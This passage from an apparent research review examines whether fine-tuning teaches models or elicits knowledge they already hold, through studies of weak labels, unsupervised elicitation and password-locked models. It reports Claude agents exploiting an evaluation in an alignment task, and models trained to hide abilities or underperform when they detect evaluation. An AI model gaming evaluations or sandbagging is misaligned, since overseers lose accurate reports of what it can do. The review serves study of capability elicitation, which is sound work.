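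The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on a single layer and examined the vector it added to the model's activations at each token. Although an adapter can add a different vector each time, these adapters added vectors that pointed almost exactly along the same line, whether the model was reading a training example or an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Adding the average of these vectors to the original model reproduced some of the wider learning, though less reliably. A constant vector trained directly did as well as the adapter or better on most tasks. The researchers suggest that the model already represents concepts such as risk, and that training only has to push its activations towards one of them.

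Their tasks did not concern truth, but Hase's small adapters could have worked in a similar way. An added vector might make the model treat every prompt as calling for a true answer. This would also fit *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, which proposes that truthful fine-tuning makes the model respond as a truthful writer would, whatever kind of writer the prompt suggests.

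A constant vector would also explain why the truth direction looks the same before and after fine-tuning. If training adds a vector $v$ to every activation in a layer, the difference between the averages for true and false statements becomes

$$(\mu^+ + v) - (\mu^- + v) = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

The direction at that layer doesn't change, even if the model's answers change completely. The hypothesis predicts this stability, but we would also see it if fine-tuning had pushed the model towards caution, exam style or anything else. We could distinguish these explanations only by the effect on later layers.

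Such a vector may be hard to identify by looking at it. For tasks in which a code name stood for a real function, Wang and colleagues tried to predict the trained vector by subtracting the activation for the code name from the activation for the function. The result worked as a steering vector in early layers but had very little similarity to the trained one, and training again from a different random start gave yet another vector. A difference between an adapter's vector and the mean-difference direction would therefore not show that the adapter does not use the model's representation of truth.

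Comparing activations across two fine-tuned copies of a model is riskier still. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. A probe could tell the two copies apart almost perfectly, but a probe could do the same with two copies trained on random data unrelated to honesty, so this separation alone is not evidence of an honesty signal. Any adapter seems to change the activations in a way that a probe can recognise. The honesty probe's direction was mostly different from the direction of this change, but its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when Zolfaghari rephrased the questions. Steering along the honesty probe's direction gave no clear result, partly because vectors large enough to have an effect often made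 the models repeat themselves or write nonsense. Du's comparison avoids confusing the adapter's effect with honesty, because it subtracts false statements from true ones within the same copy of a model.

### Few examples and many

Most of these before-and-after comparisons used far more data than Hase and colleagues did. Yang and Jia used more than 1,500 examples for each set of questions, and Liu and colleagues used up to 800 from each of 41 datasets. Zolfaghari's 500 to 800 examples per copy were among the fewest, and full post-training uses vastly more. With that much data, a model can build new mechanisms as well as use old ones, so finding that the truth signal is stronger, weaker or more accurate afterwards is little evidence of what fine-tuning on ten questions would do.

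Putting a few labelled statements in the prompt comes closer to fine-tuning on a few examples. Marks and Tegmark gave their models two labelled statements, and Du and colleagues gave theirs four. In both cases, the labels the models produced depended heavily on the truth direction, even in Du's base model. The hypothesis predicts this for a task about truth. However, neither team varied the number of labelled statements, so the dependence may have been there without them. No one seems to have published an experiment in which they fine-tuned a model on a few examples, removed the truth direction and checked whether the improvement disappeared.

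## Training with wrong, weak or missing labels

If a few examples only point a model to something it already represents, it should be possible to corrupt their labels without hurting performance much. Researchers have replaced correct labels with random ones, a weaker model's guesses, and labels the model chose itself.

The truth hypothesis needs more from the labels than elicitation in general does. They can contain mistakes, but on balance they have to favour the truth, or nothing would lead the model to truth instead of some other signal. For a linear probe, we can work out how much mistakes matter. If the labels are right for a fraction $c$ of questions with $m$ options, and pick a wrong option at random otherwise, the expected first training step is

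$$w_1 = \eta\left(c - \frac{1}{m}\right)(\mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}})$$

With four options and 90 per cent correct labels, the expected training step points the same way as with perfect labels and is 87 per cent as long. Random labels are right a quarter of the time, which makes the expected step zero. If every label is wrong, the expected step points in the opposite direction, towards falsehood.

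### Random labels in the prompt

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They put 16 examples in the prompt, with either correct or random labels. Random labels lowered scores by at most 5 points compared with correct ones. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

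They then made every label wrong. On four multiple-choice datasets, including the ARC science questions that Hase and colleagues used, GPT-J kept 97 per cent of the improvement that correct examples gave. On classification tasks, it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no examples.

A model can't learn science from wrong answers, so this result is strong evidence that the examples elicit existing knowledge. But it is a problem for the truth hypothesis, because sixteen false answers contain no signal to answer truthfully, and in Ravfogel's experiments false statements made a correct continuation less likely.

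Min and colleagues changed one feature of the examples at a time to find out what did help. Replacing the questions with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. When the examples no longer paired inputs with labels, the model did about as well as with no examples, or worse. The examples seem to have helped by showing the layout, the possible answers and the kind of text to expect. This is mostly format learning, which does not require correct labels. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) similarly reports that shuffling the labels did not make models that process audio any less likely to reply in the required form.

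The effect of unrelated sentences also weakens Hase's argument against format learning. The trivial questions led to lower scores than real exam questions, but they also differed in content, and Min's results suggest that this kind of difference can lower scores whatever the labels are. The exam questions may simply have made it clearer what kind of task it was.

A weaker form of the truth hypothesis could still be true. In pretraining text, correct answers usually follow exam questions, so the exam format alone might lead a model to use its truth signal. In that case, it would not matter whether the answers in the examples were true.

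### When the labels do matter

The effect of wrong labels varies more between tasks than Min's averages show. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) repeated the experiment on 17 classification datasets and found that accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each additional percentage point of wrong labels. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J scored as much as 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. Labels mattered least on tasks where the model barely beat guessing even with correct labels, and so had little accuracy to lose.

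*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) tested Llama-2-70b, the model behind most of Hase's results. The paper measured the log probability of the correct label, which can fall even when the model still ranks the same label first. Random labels lowered this log probability on all nine tasks. On news topics it fell by 0.80, so the correct label typically became about 2.2 times less likely. The effect grew with the number of examples and was stronger in larger models. Min and colleagues had mostly used 16 examples, and only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters.

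Models can also learn new information from examples in a prompt. Kossen and colleagues asked Llama-2 models which of two researchers had written a private message. The models could not have known the researchers' writing styles from pretraining, but their accuracy rose above chance as they saw more labelled messages.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes task recognition, in which the examples show the model which familiar task to do, from task learning, in which the model picks up a new relation between inputs and labels. Task recognition works without correct labels, and only task learning improves with larger models and more examples. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the two to different attention heads, so a single prompt can involve both.

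*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) swapped the labels in every example in the prompt, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. Small models mostly ignored the change. The larger text-davinci-002 followed the examples, and its average accuracy across several tasks fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent. Reversing its answers would have made 77.5 per cent of them correct, so it could still tell the categories apart and had learned from the prompt to swap their names. Instruction-tuned models were less likely to follow the reversed labels. Accuracy fell as low as 31 per cent for the base versions of PaLM, but did not fall below chance for the instruction-tuned versions.

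Labels can also control the output without carrying any useful information. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models eight examples, all labelled "cat", then asked about descriptions of dogs. Accuracy was at most 12 per cent. Because "cat" was a reasonable answer after eight identical labels, Liu also used a mixture of five meaningless labels, such as "foo" and "vex". Four models tested this way gave those words 42 to 67 per cent of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2 per cent.

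In one of the models, Llama-3.2-1B, Liu converted the activations at each layer directly into words. When the answer in every example was "cat", the middle layers favoured "dog" almost every time, and later layers replaced it with "cat". Liu interprets this as the model computing the correct answer and then overriding it. But Liu measured accuracy only on items whose correct answer was "dog", so a middle layer that favoured "dog" regardless of the input would score just as well.

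### Students that outperform their teachers

A weaker model's mistakes are harder to overcome than random ones, because they follow patterns that another model could learn. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a larger base model on those labels. The models were from the GPT-4 family and differed in pretraining compute by up to seven orders of magnitude.

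They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which Mallen and colleagues also used for their probes. Here the gap is between the teacher's score and a ceiling, which is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. The PGR is the share of that gap that the student closes. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the PGR is 50 per cent. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has a PGR of zero.

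| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Results with other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and largest student, up from about 25% |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, sometimes above 40% with teachers closer to the student | Higher when models of intermediate size passed on the labels |
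| Preferences between chatbot replies | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | 30 to 40% with extra training on the replies and the best stopping point |

The best result on language tasks came from rewarding the student for confident predictions even when they contradicted the teacher. The 30 to 40 per cent figure on chatbot replies is not achievable in practice, because the researchers needed correct labels to find the best point to stop training.

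Unlike the SGR, the PGR uses the teacher's score as its baseline rather than the student's score before training. If the student in the example already scored 75 per cent with no examples, its PGR would be 50 per cent even though training had added nothing. Burns and colleagues found that zero-shot accuracy on seven language tasks was poor for most models but much better for the largest, so what the largest students could do before training may explain part of their success.

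### What makes a concept salient

Burns and colleagues suggest that weak labels are enough when the right concept is already salient in the strong model. The teacher then only needs to indicate which concept to use. Salience is hard to define, and the paper lists its definition as an open question. The explanation is circular if the only sign that a concept is salient is that weak labels can elicit it.

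The experiments offer some independent evidence. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, although they had more capacity to learn them. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell, as if it had found the intended concept before it learned the teacher's errors. To make the concept more salient without using labels, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of both good and bad chatbot replies, which raised the PGR on preferences by about 10 to 20 points.

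Their probes give the most direct evidence about representations. A linear probe trained with correct labels on the base model's final layer was right 72 per cent of the time, averaged over several language tasks. After fine-tuning on weak labels, a new probe trained with correct labels reached 78 per cent. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82 per cent. Training on weak labels therefore made the correct answers easier to read with a linear probe, despite the mistakes in those labels. This may mean that training improved the representation, or that it carried information from the middle layers to the last, as Hase's explanation suggests. Probing every layer before and after training could distinguish these possibilities.

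A student can also outperform its teacher by averaging out the teacher's random mistakes. Suppose a teacher labels yes-or-no questions with 80 per cent accuracy and errs at random. The formula at the start of the section then gives an expected first step in the same direction as with perfect labels but 60 per cent as long, so about three times as many examples would make up for the noise. A model with no prior concept could also average out these errors. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because real teachers make systematic mistakes, but it may account for part of the PGR.

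Training with weak labels can also work for concepts other than truth. The students improved at choosing chess moves and predicting which replies people prefer. In a separate experiment, AlexNet, an early image classifier, labeled images for a vision model that had learned from images without labels. The vision model also did better than AlexNet.

The experiments may also make the problem look too easy. The student had learned from human text, not from a small model's outputs, so its teacher's mistakes were unfamiliar. Human mistakes would be much more familiar, and a model could learn to reproduce them, as the human simulator does.

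Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, model mathematically how a concept could be partly known in advance. Their strong model is a two-layer network that has already learned, for each task, a small set of directions that contains the right one. Training on weak labels then identifies which one it is. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of training steps grows as $s^{3/2}$, where $s$ is the dimension of that set. With $s = 100$ this is 1,000 steps, each using one example, however many dimensions the activations have. Without such prior knowledge, the number of examples would have to grow at least in proportion to the full dimension of the activations, which might be 8,192. The proof guarantees accuracy only up to a limit set partly by the teacher's own errors, so it explains how a student can learn efficiently from a weak teacher but not why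 the student would outperform that teacher.

It is also unclear how far a high PGR carries over to other settings. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* (2026) describes a search for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher. Two human researchers reached a PGR of 23 per cent on a chat dataset in seven days, and Claude agents raised it to 97 per cent in five more days. But Anthropic reports that the agents found unexpected ways to exploit the evaluation. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains disappeared in production.

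### Labels that the model chooses itself

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without outside labels altogether. Hase was one of the researchers. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels $D$ that maximises

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how well the pretrained model can predict each label $y_i$ from its question $x_i$ and all the other labelled questions. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem that are both labelled true. Without the $I(D)$ term, the method could give every item the same label, which would be perfectly predictable.

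The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an item, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, repairs any contradictions and recalculates the score. It always keeps changes that raise the score. It also keeps some that lower it, though less often as the search goes on, so that it can escape a poor set of early labels. The constant $\alpha$ usually started at 50, which gives predictability far more weight than a few contradictions. When each contradictory pair is counted in both orders, one contradiction lowers the score only as much as a 4 per cent drop in the probability of a single label, which helps explain why the method needs a separate repair step.

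The table shows accuracy after Llama 3 models trained on these labels or on labels from outside.

| Task | ICM labels (%) | Outside labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to GSM8k problems | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0 | 65.5 (human annotators) |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct labels) |

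Wen and colleagues also made sets of labels that were as accurate as ICM's but with mistakes in random places. These worked substantially worse in the prompt. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better, including where they are wrong. If so, labels that express a concept the model already has are more useful than equally accurate labels that don't.

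ICM failed when the model did not already connect the intended concept with the task. The researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked Llama 70B to choose the better poem in each pair. ICM did no better than guessing. The model could almost certainly detect the word "sun", but it did not associate the word with the quality of a poem. Correct labels could have shown it the rule, but a search for coherent labels does not favor this rule over others.

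The successful tasks had no labels, but their prompts named the concept by asking whether a claim was true, or whether one reply was more helpful and harmless than another. On the first three tasks, the prompt alone often gave accuracy no better than chance, so the model also needed examples.

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026) used the same datasets and found that prompts with randomly labelled examples recovered 53 to 93 per cent of the accuracy gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. If correct labels raised accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent, for example, random labels would raise it to between 71 and 87 per cent. Much of ICM's improvement could therefore come from the model learning the format.

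It is also uncertain which part of the score matters most. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* concludes that it is mutual predictability, but follow-up experiments made this less certain, according to an edit to the forum post about the paper. A commenter who was replicating the method found that consistency seemed to matter much more.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes, on theoretical grounds, that ICM succeeds because coherence favours the sets of labels that the pretrained model can describe most briefly. This helps when the truth is simple for the model to describe, but *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* warns that simple unsupervised methods may fail where human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong.

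### When something is more salient than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how well unsupervised elicitation methods work when another feature is more salient than truth. They gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B one correct and one incorrect solution to each GSM8k problem. They then changed one of the two at random, for instance by adding exclamation marks or saying that a character agreed with it. These changes were unrelated to correctness but made the methods less accurate, and the most salient changes reduced accuracy the most.

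The methods included CCS, prompts with labels the model had generated itself, and a probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" statements. This probe is close to what Hase and colleagues had in mind, because it is trained on easy true and false statements and then tested on harder material. None of the methods worked reliably on all the datasets. Combining labelled easy examples with unlabelled hard ones, or combining several predictors, helped only partly.

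In another test, each statement by a politician or public figure had two unrelated labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. The prompt specified which to judge. Most methods did well on political leaning and badly on accuracy, because they had found the most salient difference between the statements regardless of the prompt.

A general truth signal could explain why so many different concepts can be elicited, because even labels that seem unrelated to truth can be written as claims that are true or false, such as "this review is positive" or "this reply is more helpful". Canavan and colleagues used this form for comments on news sites. Each item claimed that a comment had a certain feature, such as being toxic or sexually explicit. If the methods had found a general truth signal, they should have worked for every feature the model could judge. Most of the methods worked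 well for toxicity but poorly for less salient features. The model may have been worse at judging those features, but the simpler explanation is that the methods had found toxicity itself.

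## Experiments in which the model's prior knowledge is known

Researchers can directly distinguish eliciting knowledge from teaching it if they know what a model could do before they fine-tuned it. Some find this out by testing the model on thousands of facts before fine-tuning. Others train a model to hide an ability and then try to bring it back.

### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested Google's base model PaLM 2-S on questions such as where a place is or what someone does for a living. They asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples in the prompt. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They then sorted the facts into four categories.

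| Category | Most likely answer | Sampled answers | Share of facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not needed | 24 |
| Maybe known | Right with some prompts | Not needed | 23 |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17 |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36 |

The unknown category seems reliable. Whichever category the model was fine-tuned on, it later answered at most 3.2 per cent of new questions from the unknown category correctly. The weakly known category is more doubtful, because it can include lucky guesses. In one of the paper's examples, the model gave a journalist's occupation as musician in one sample and journalist in another.

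They then fine-tuned the model on sets of about 6,000 questions, varying the share of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When half the facts were unknown, accuracy on new questions peaked at 43.0 per cent after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned all the examples, and accuracy had fallen to 38.8 per cent. Leaving out the unknown facts hardly changed the peak accuracy but prevented most of the later fall.

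A simple equation describes this pattern fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.86:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and $u$ is the same share for unknown examples. In a set with equal numbers of each, learning all the known examples adds about 3.7 points, and learning all the unknown ones subtracts about 4.2.

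Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on one category at a time. The table gives accuracy on new questions, in per cent.

| Training examples | All questions, at the peak | Highly known, at the peak | Maybe known, at the peak | All questions, after 50 passes | Highly known, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
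| Weakly known | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

Even after training only on facts it didn't know, the model answered 95.6 per cent of the highly known questions correctly at the peak. Those examples could teach it little besides the format, so learning the format seems to be enough for facts a model knows well. On the maybe-known questions, the choice of examples changed accuracy by 17 points although all the examples had the same format, so learning the format isn't enough for facts the model knows less well.

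These results complicate the truth hypothesis, because every training answer was true. If true answers were enough to make a model rely on its truth signal, unknown facts should have worked as well as known ones. Perhaps an example makes the model rely on the signal only if the model already represents the answer as true. For an unknown fact, the label would then act like a random one. That would explain why unknown facts were less useful early in training, but not why learning them did harm later.

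### How much faster a model learns what it half knows

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* measured this difference in speed. Besides the gene-term test described earlier, the study fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match 800 medical terms, such as "ataxia", with their seven-digit identifiers. Each pass through the data included five differently worded questions per term. Before fine-tuning, the model gave the right identifier for 2.8 per cent of terms.

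The model needed an average of 2.9 passes, or about 15 questions per term, to learn an identifier it had produced at least once in 50 random samples before training. It needed an average of 11.4 passes, or about 57 questions per term, to learn one it had never produced. After 20 passes, it had learned 98 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers accounted for how often the terms and identifiers appear in the medical literature. Lucky guesses are also much less of a problem with identifiers than with occupations.

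Fine-tuning can therefore teach new facts, but it brings out half-known ones several times faster. In both cases, the model trained on the same facts it later had to recall. The experiments showed little of the transfer that Hase and colleagues wanted to explain. In the test on gene terms, the model learned only about 6 per cent of the terms left out of training. It also gave a wrong identifier at some point in training for 24 of the 43 gene terms it had known at the start, and this happened more often for terms that were not in the training data.

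### Weakly stored facts and shortcuts

A fact can be useless or even harmful as a training example although the model saw it in pretraining. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) explain why in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*. A model can answer a question such as "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?" by recalling something about Wallock, or by taking a shortcut and giving a common occupation, such as actor. If the model has stored the fact only weakly, the shortcut may contribute more to the right answer than recall does, and training then strengthens the shortcut.

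They worked this out for a transformer with one layer. The model reads a token for the subject, $s$, and a token for the type of question, $p$. It combines what each contributes to the scores of the possible answers:

$$\alpha\,W_V\phi(s) + (1-\alpha)\,W_V\phi(p)$$

The vector $\phi(t)$ stands for token $t$, the matrix $W_V$ contains the memorised associations, and $\alpha$ is the share of attention the model gives to the subject. Ghosal and colleagues define a fact's *factual salience* as the score that the subject alone gives to the right answer $a$:

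$$S(s,r,a) = \phi(a)^T W_V\,\phi(s)$$

where $r$ is the relation, such as occupation.

Suppose the right answer is "botanist". A famous botanist's name gives this answer a score of 4, an obscure botanist's name gives it 1, and the question gives "actor" a score of 2. If the model divides its attention equally between the name and the question, "botanist" scores 2 against 1 for "actor" when the person is famous, but only 0.5 against 1 when the person is obscure. The model has still stored the obscure fact, and would answer correctly if it gave more than two thirds of its attention to the name.

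Ghosal and colleagues proved that each training step shifts attention towards whichever token does more to correct the model's current prediction. For a low-salience fact, that is often the question token. The same token appears in every question of that type, so the shift makes the model attend less to all subjects, including famous ones. Training on high-salience facts has the opposite effect.

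To test this in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers built two training sets, one about popular subjects and the other about obscure ones. Every answer in both sets was "USA", "Soccer" or "Actor", and none of these was correct for any test question. The model's accuracy was 20.1 per cent without fine-tuning, 44.5 per cent after training on popular subjects and 37.4 per cent after training on obscure ones. Learning the answer format may account for much of the improvement over no fine-tuning, but it can't explain the difference between the two sets. The model trained on obscure subjects also paid less attention to the names in the test questions, as the theory predicts.

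Results on MMLU history questions were similar. Training on the half more familiar to the model gave 61.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 55.6 per cent for the less familiar half and 58.8 per cent for all the questions. Gekhman's results differ slightly, since the best training examples were facts for which the model gave the right answer only some of the time. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because the more familiar half of a dataset can include many such facts.

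This account explains why the choice of examples matters without assuming that the model represents truth. Salience measures how strongly a subject is associated with its answer, and the one-layer model has nothing that marks a statement as true or false. If large models work the same way, good examples may help mainly by directing attention to the subject of the question.

### Whether training loosens the tie between answers and knowledge

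The knowledge that seems to disappear after training on unknown facts is often still in the model. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on facts it either knew or didn't know. On new questions of the same kind, the model was right 40.3 per cent of the time after training on known facts and 28.3 per cent after training on unknown ones. The researchers then added worked examples or step-by-step reasoning to the test prompts. In one comparison, this raised the two scores to 43.5 and 41.6 per cent, reducing the gap from 12 points to 2. In some other cases, the model trained on unknown facts scored higher with the new prompts than the one trained on known facts.

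Since the prompts didn't contain the answers, the model fine-tuned on unknown facts must have kept most of the knowledge it was failing to use. One interpretation is that training on unknown facts makes a model's answers depend less on its knowledge, because it rewards the model for giving answers it could not have recalled. No study has measured this dependence directly, so this remains an inference.

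Some of Gekhman's other results fit this interpretation. Learning unknown answers to one type of question, such as where a place is, also lowered accuracy on types left out of training, such as who founded an organisation. When the researchers replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", longer training didn't lower accuracy on the questions the model answered, which was 61.8 per cent both at the peak and after 50 passes. The share of questions it answered fell from 59 to 56 per cent. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that adding a small number of known facts late in training also reduced the harm.

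Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, looked for the same effect in ordinary instruction data. They identified which claims in the training responses Qwen3-4B-Base could already recall, then built three training sets in which 100, 50 or 0 per cent of the factual claims were known. Each set had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. When the researchers asked the trained models for 500 short biographies, the model trained on only known claims refused 214 times, while the other two refused 13 and 4 times. In the biographies it wrote, 52 per cent of the claims had support, compared with 39 or 40 per cent for the others.

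The three sets contained equally many refusals, so the difference probably comes from how the refusals related to the model's knowledge. In the set with only known claims, the examples gave answers where the model had the relevant knowledge and refusals where it didn't. In the other sets, the answers contained many unknown claims. This supports the idea that fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken the link between having knowledge and answering. However, the model trained on the set with only known claims produced biographies with fewer supported claims in total (2,679) than the model trained on equal parts known and unknown claims (4,268).

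Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, offer a different explanation, which is that new facts interfere with similar old ones. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other well-known facts rose to 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. When they also penalised the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy, accuracy fell by only about 2 points.

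To test whether interference or a habit of guessing caused the loss of accuracy, the researchers taught the model which country each invented place was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million such facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with realistic names but by no more than 4 with random identifiers. If the model had just learned to guess, both kinds of name should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts. With 10,000 facts, making the names gradually less realistic reduced the loss from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and 2.1.

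This is strong evidence for interference, but it doesn't rule out learned guessing. A model can easily distinguish "Loc_fcfb46ee" from "Milan", so it could learn to make up answers for identifiers without doing the same for cities. Gekhman's regression suggests that both may contribute. Learning unknown facts did less than half as much damage on new question types as on those used in training (coefficients of −3.0 and −8.3). Interference would explain why most of the damage was close to the training data, and learned guessing why some of it spread further.

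Kaplan's results are also a problem for Ghosal's explanation. When the team trained only the attention layers, the model learned almost none of the unknown facts and was right on 93 per cent of the other well-known facts. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, it was right on 78 per cent of those well-known facts, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. So a shift of attention towards the type of question can't be the main cause of the damage in this experiment. It may matter more for the obscure but previously seen facts that Ghosal and colleagues studied.

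### Abilities hidden behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities that they had already confirmed the models had. They trained one model, a 7-billion-parameter Deepseek model, to write good programs when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate the poor programs written by Pythia-1B. They then fine-tuned the locked model on good answers without using the password. The setup resembles the experiments with models trained to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob", but the aim here was to restore the right answers, not just detect them.

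When the answers were long, as with programs and worked mathematics, one good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. On MMLU, recovery took a few hundred demonstrations. An MMLU answer is a choice among four letters, which gives at most two bits of information, while a program gives far more and is harder to memorise.

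Demonstrations from one area also restored abilities in others. After training on 512 demonstrations from one branch of mathematics or one range of difficulty, the model did as well across all of MATH as after training on examples from the whole set. Training also transferred between mathematics and programming, and usually did so even when each area had its own password, though on MMLU transfer varied by subject. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that "ground-truth in general" may be more salient to the model than the truth about a single subject such as biology.

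This is close to the truth hypothesis, but some of the team's other findings don't fit it well. Training on correct answers from an area they had never locked was not very effective, although a general truth signal should have applied there too. Fine-tuning on the weak model's own poor answers slightly improved performance on two of the four tasks. The demonstrations may therefore have disrupted the rule for when to imitate the weak model, without directing the locked model toward the truth.

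A model also doesn't need to represent the truth of statements to have an ability that demonstrations can restore. In another experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained transformers with 18 million parameters to apply a series of functions to rows of four digits. These models had never been trained on ordinary text, but a small number of demonstrations still unlocked them. Fast elicitation therefore isn't specific to question answering, and finding it in question answering isn't evidence that a truth signal is responsible.

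### A switch that is general but is not truth

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of recovering hidden abilities. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that in that study, prompting and fine-tuning could work but activation steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning succeeded. These results seemed to suggest that restoring an ability takes more than adding a vector to a model's activations.

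Le and colleagues got much better results by setting the activation to a particular value along a direction instead of adding a fixed amount. They compared the model's activations when it answered properly and when it hid its ability, and took the mean difference as the direction $v$. They then changed each activation $h$ to

$$h - v\,(v^T h) + t^* v$$

The first two terms remove the activation's component along $v$, and the last term replaces it with $t^*$, the average value when the model answered properly. In one locked Qwen2.5-1.5B model, the value was −28 when the ability was hidden and 68 when it wasn't. Answers improved sharply only after the value had moved about 61 per cent of the way from −28 to 68, to around 31. A smaller change, or setting the value to zero, could therefore leave the model locked.

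On multiple-choice questions, this method recovered between 94 and 101 per cent of the hidden performance in eleven models, about as much as fine-tuning did. Two pairs of activations were enough to recover 97 per cent in two of the models, and five pairs recovered 100 per cent. On programming, the method worked well for three specialised models but recovered only 39 per cent in a general one.

A direction that the researchers found using school science questions also restored answers about hazardous biology. Judging only by the model's answers, this transfer across topics looks just like what the truth hypothesis predicts.

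But the direction seems to represent whether the model is hiding its ability, not which statements are true. When Le and colleagues used a prompt to make a model answer wrongly, they found a different direction, which recovered almost nothing in a model locked by fine-tuning. A general truth direction should have been the same in both cases. A switch for hiding ability might still control whether answers follow a truth signal, but the results can be explained without a truth signal. A few examples could therefore also produce broad transfer in an ordinary base model through a similar switch.

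### Hidden abilities and unused ones

A password-locked model may be unusually easy to restore, because its developers have usually trained it recently to do the task well, then added a simple rule for when not to. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this may make the hidden behaviour more salient than an ability that a model happens not to use. In the experiment with digits, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked afterwards.

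In other respects, a lock can make elicitation harder. Greenblatt's MMLU model needed hundreds of demonstrations, but an ordinary base model may need fewer, because Greenblatt's had learned to give poor answers even after a correct example in the prompt. Le and colleagues tested locked models with an additional defence that keeps redirecting their activations. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19 per cent of the hidden performance, although the models still did well when given the password. A failed attempt at elicitation is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

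Training can produce a similar switch without a password. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make models answer wrongly whenever a prompt suggested they were being evaluated. Their recovery method restored at least 95 per cent of the lost performance in three model families, but it usually failed when the models had learned to spread the suppression over a longer answer. It is still unknown whether the method works on abilities that models suppress without such training.

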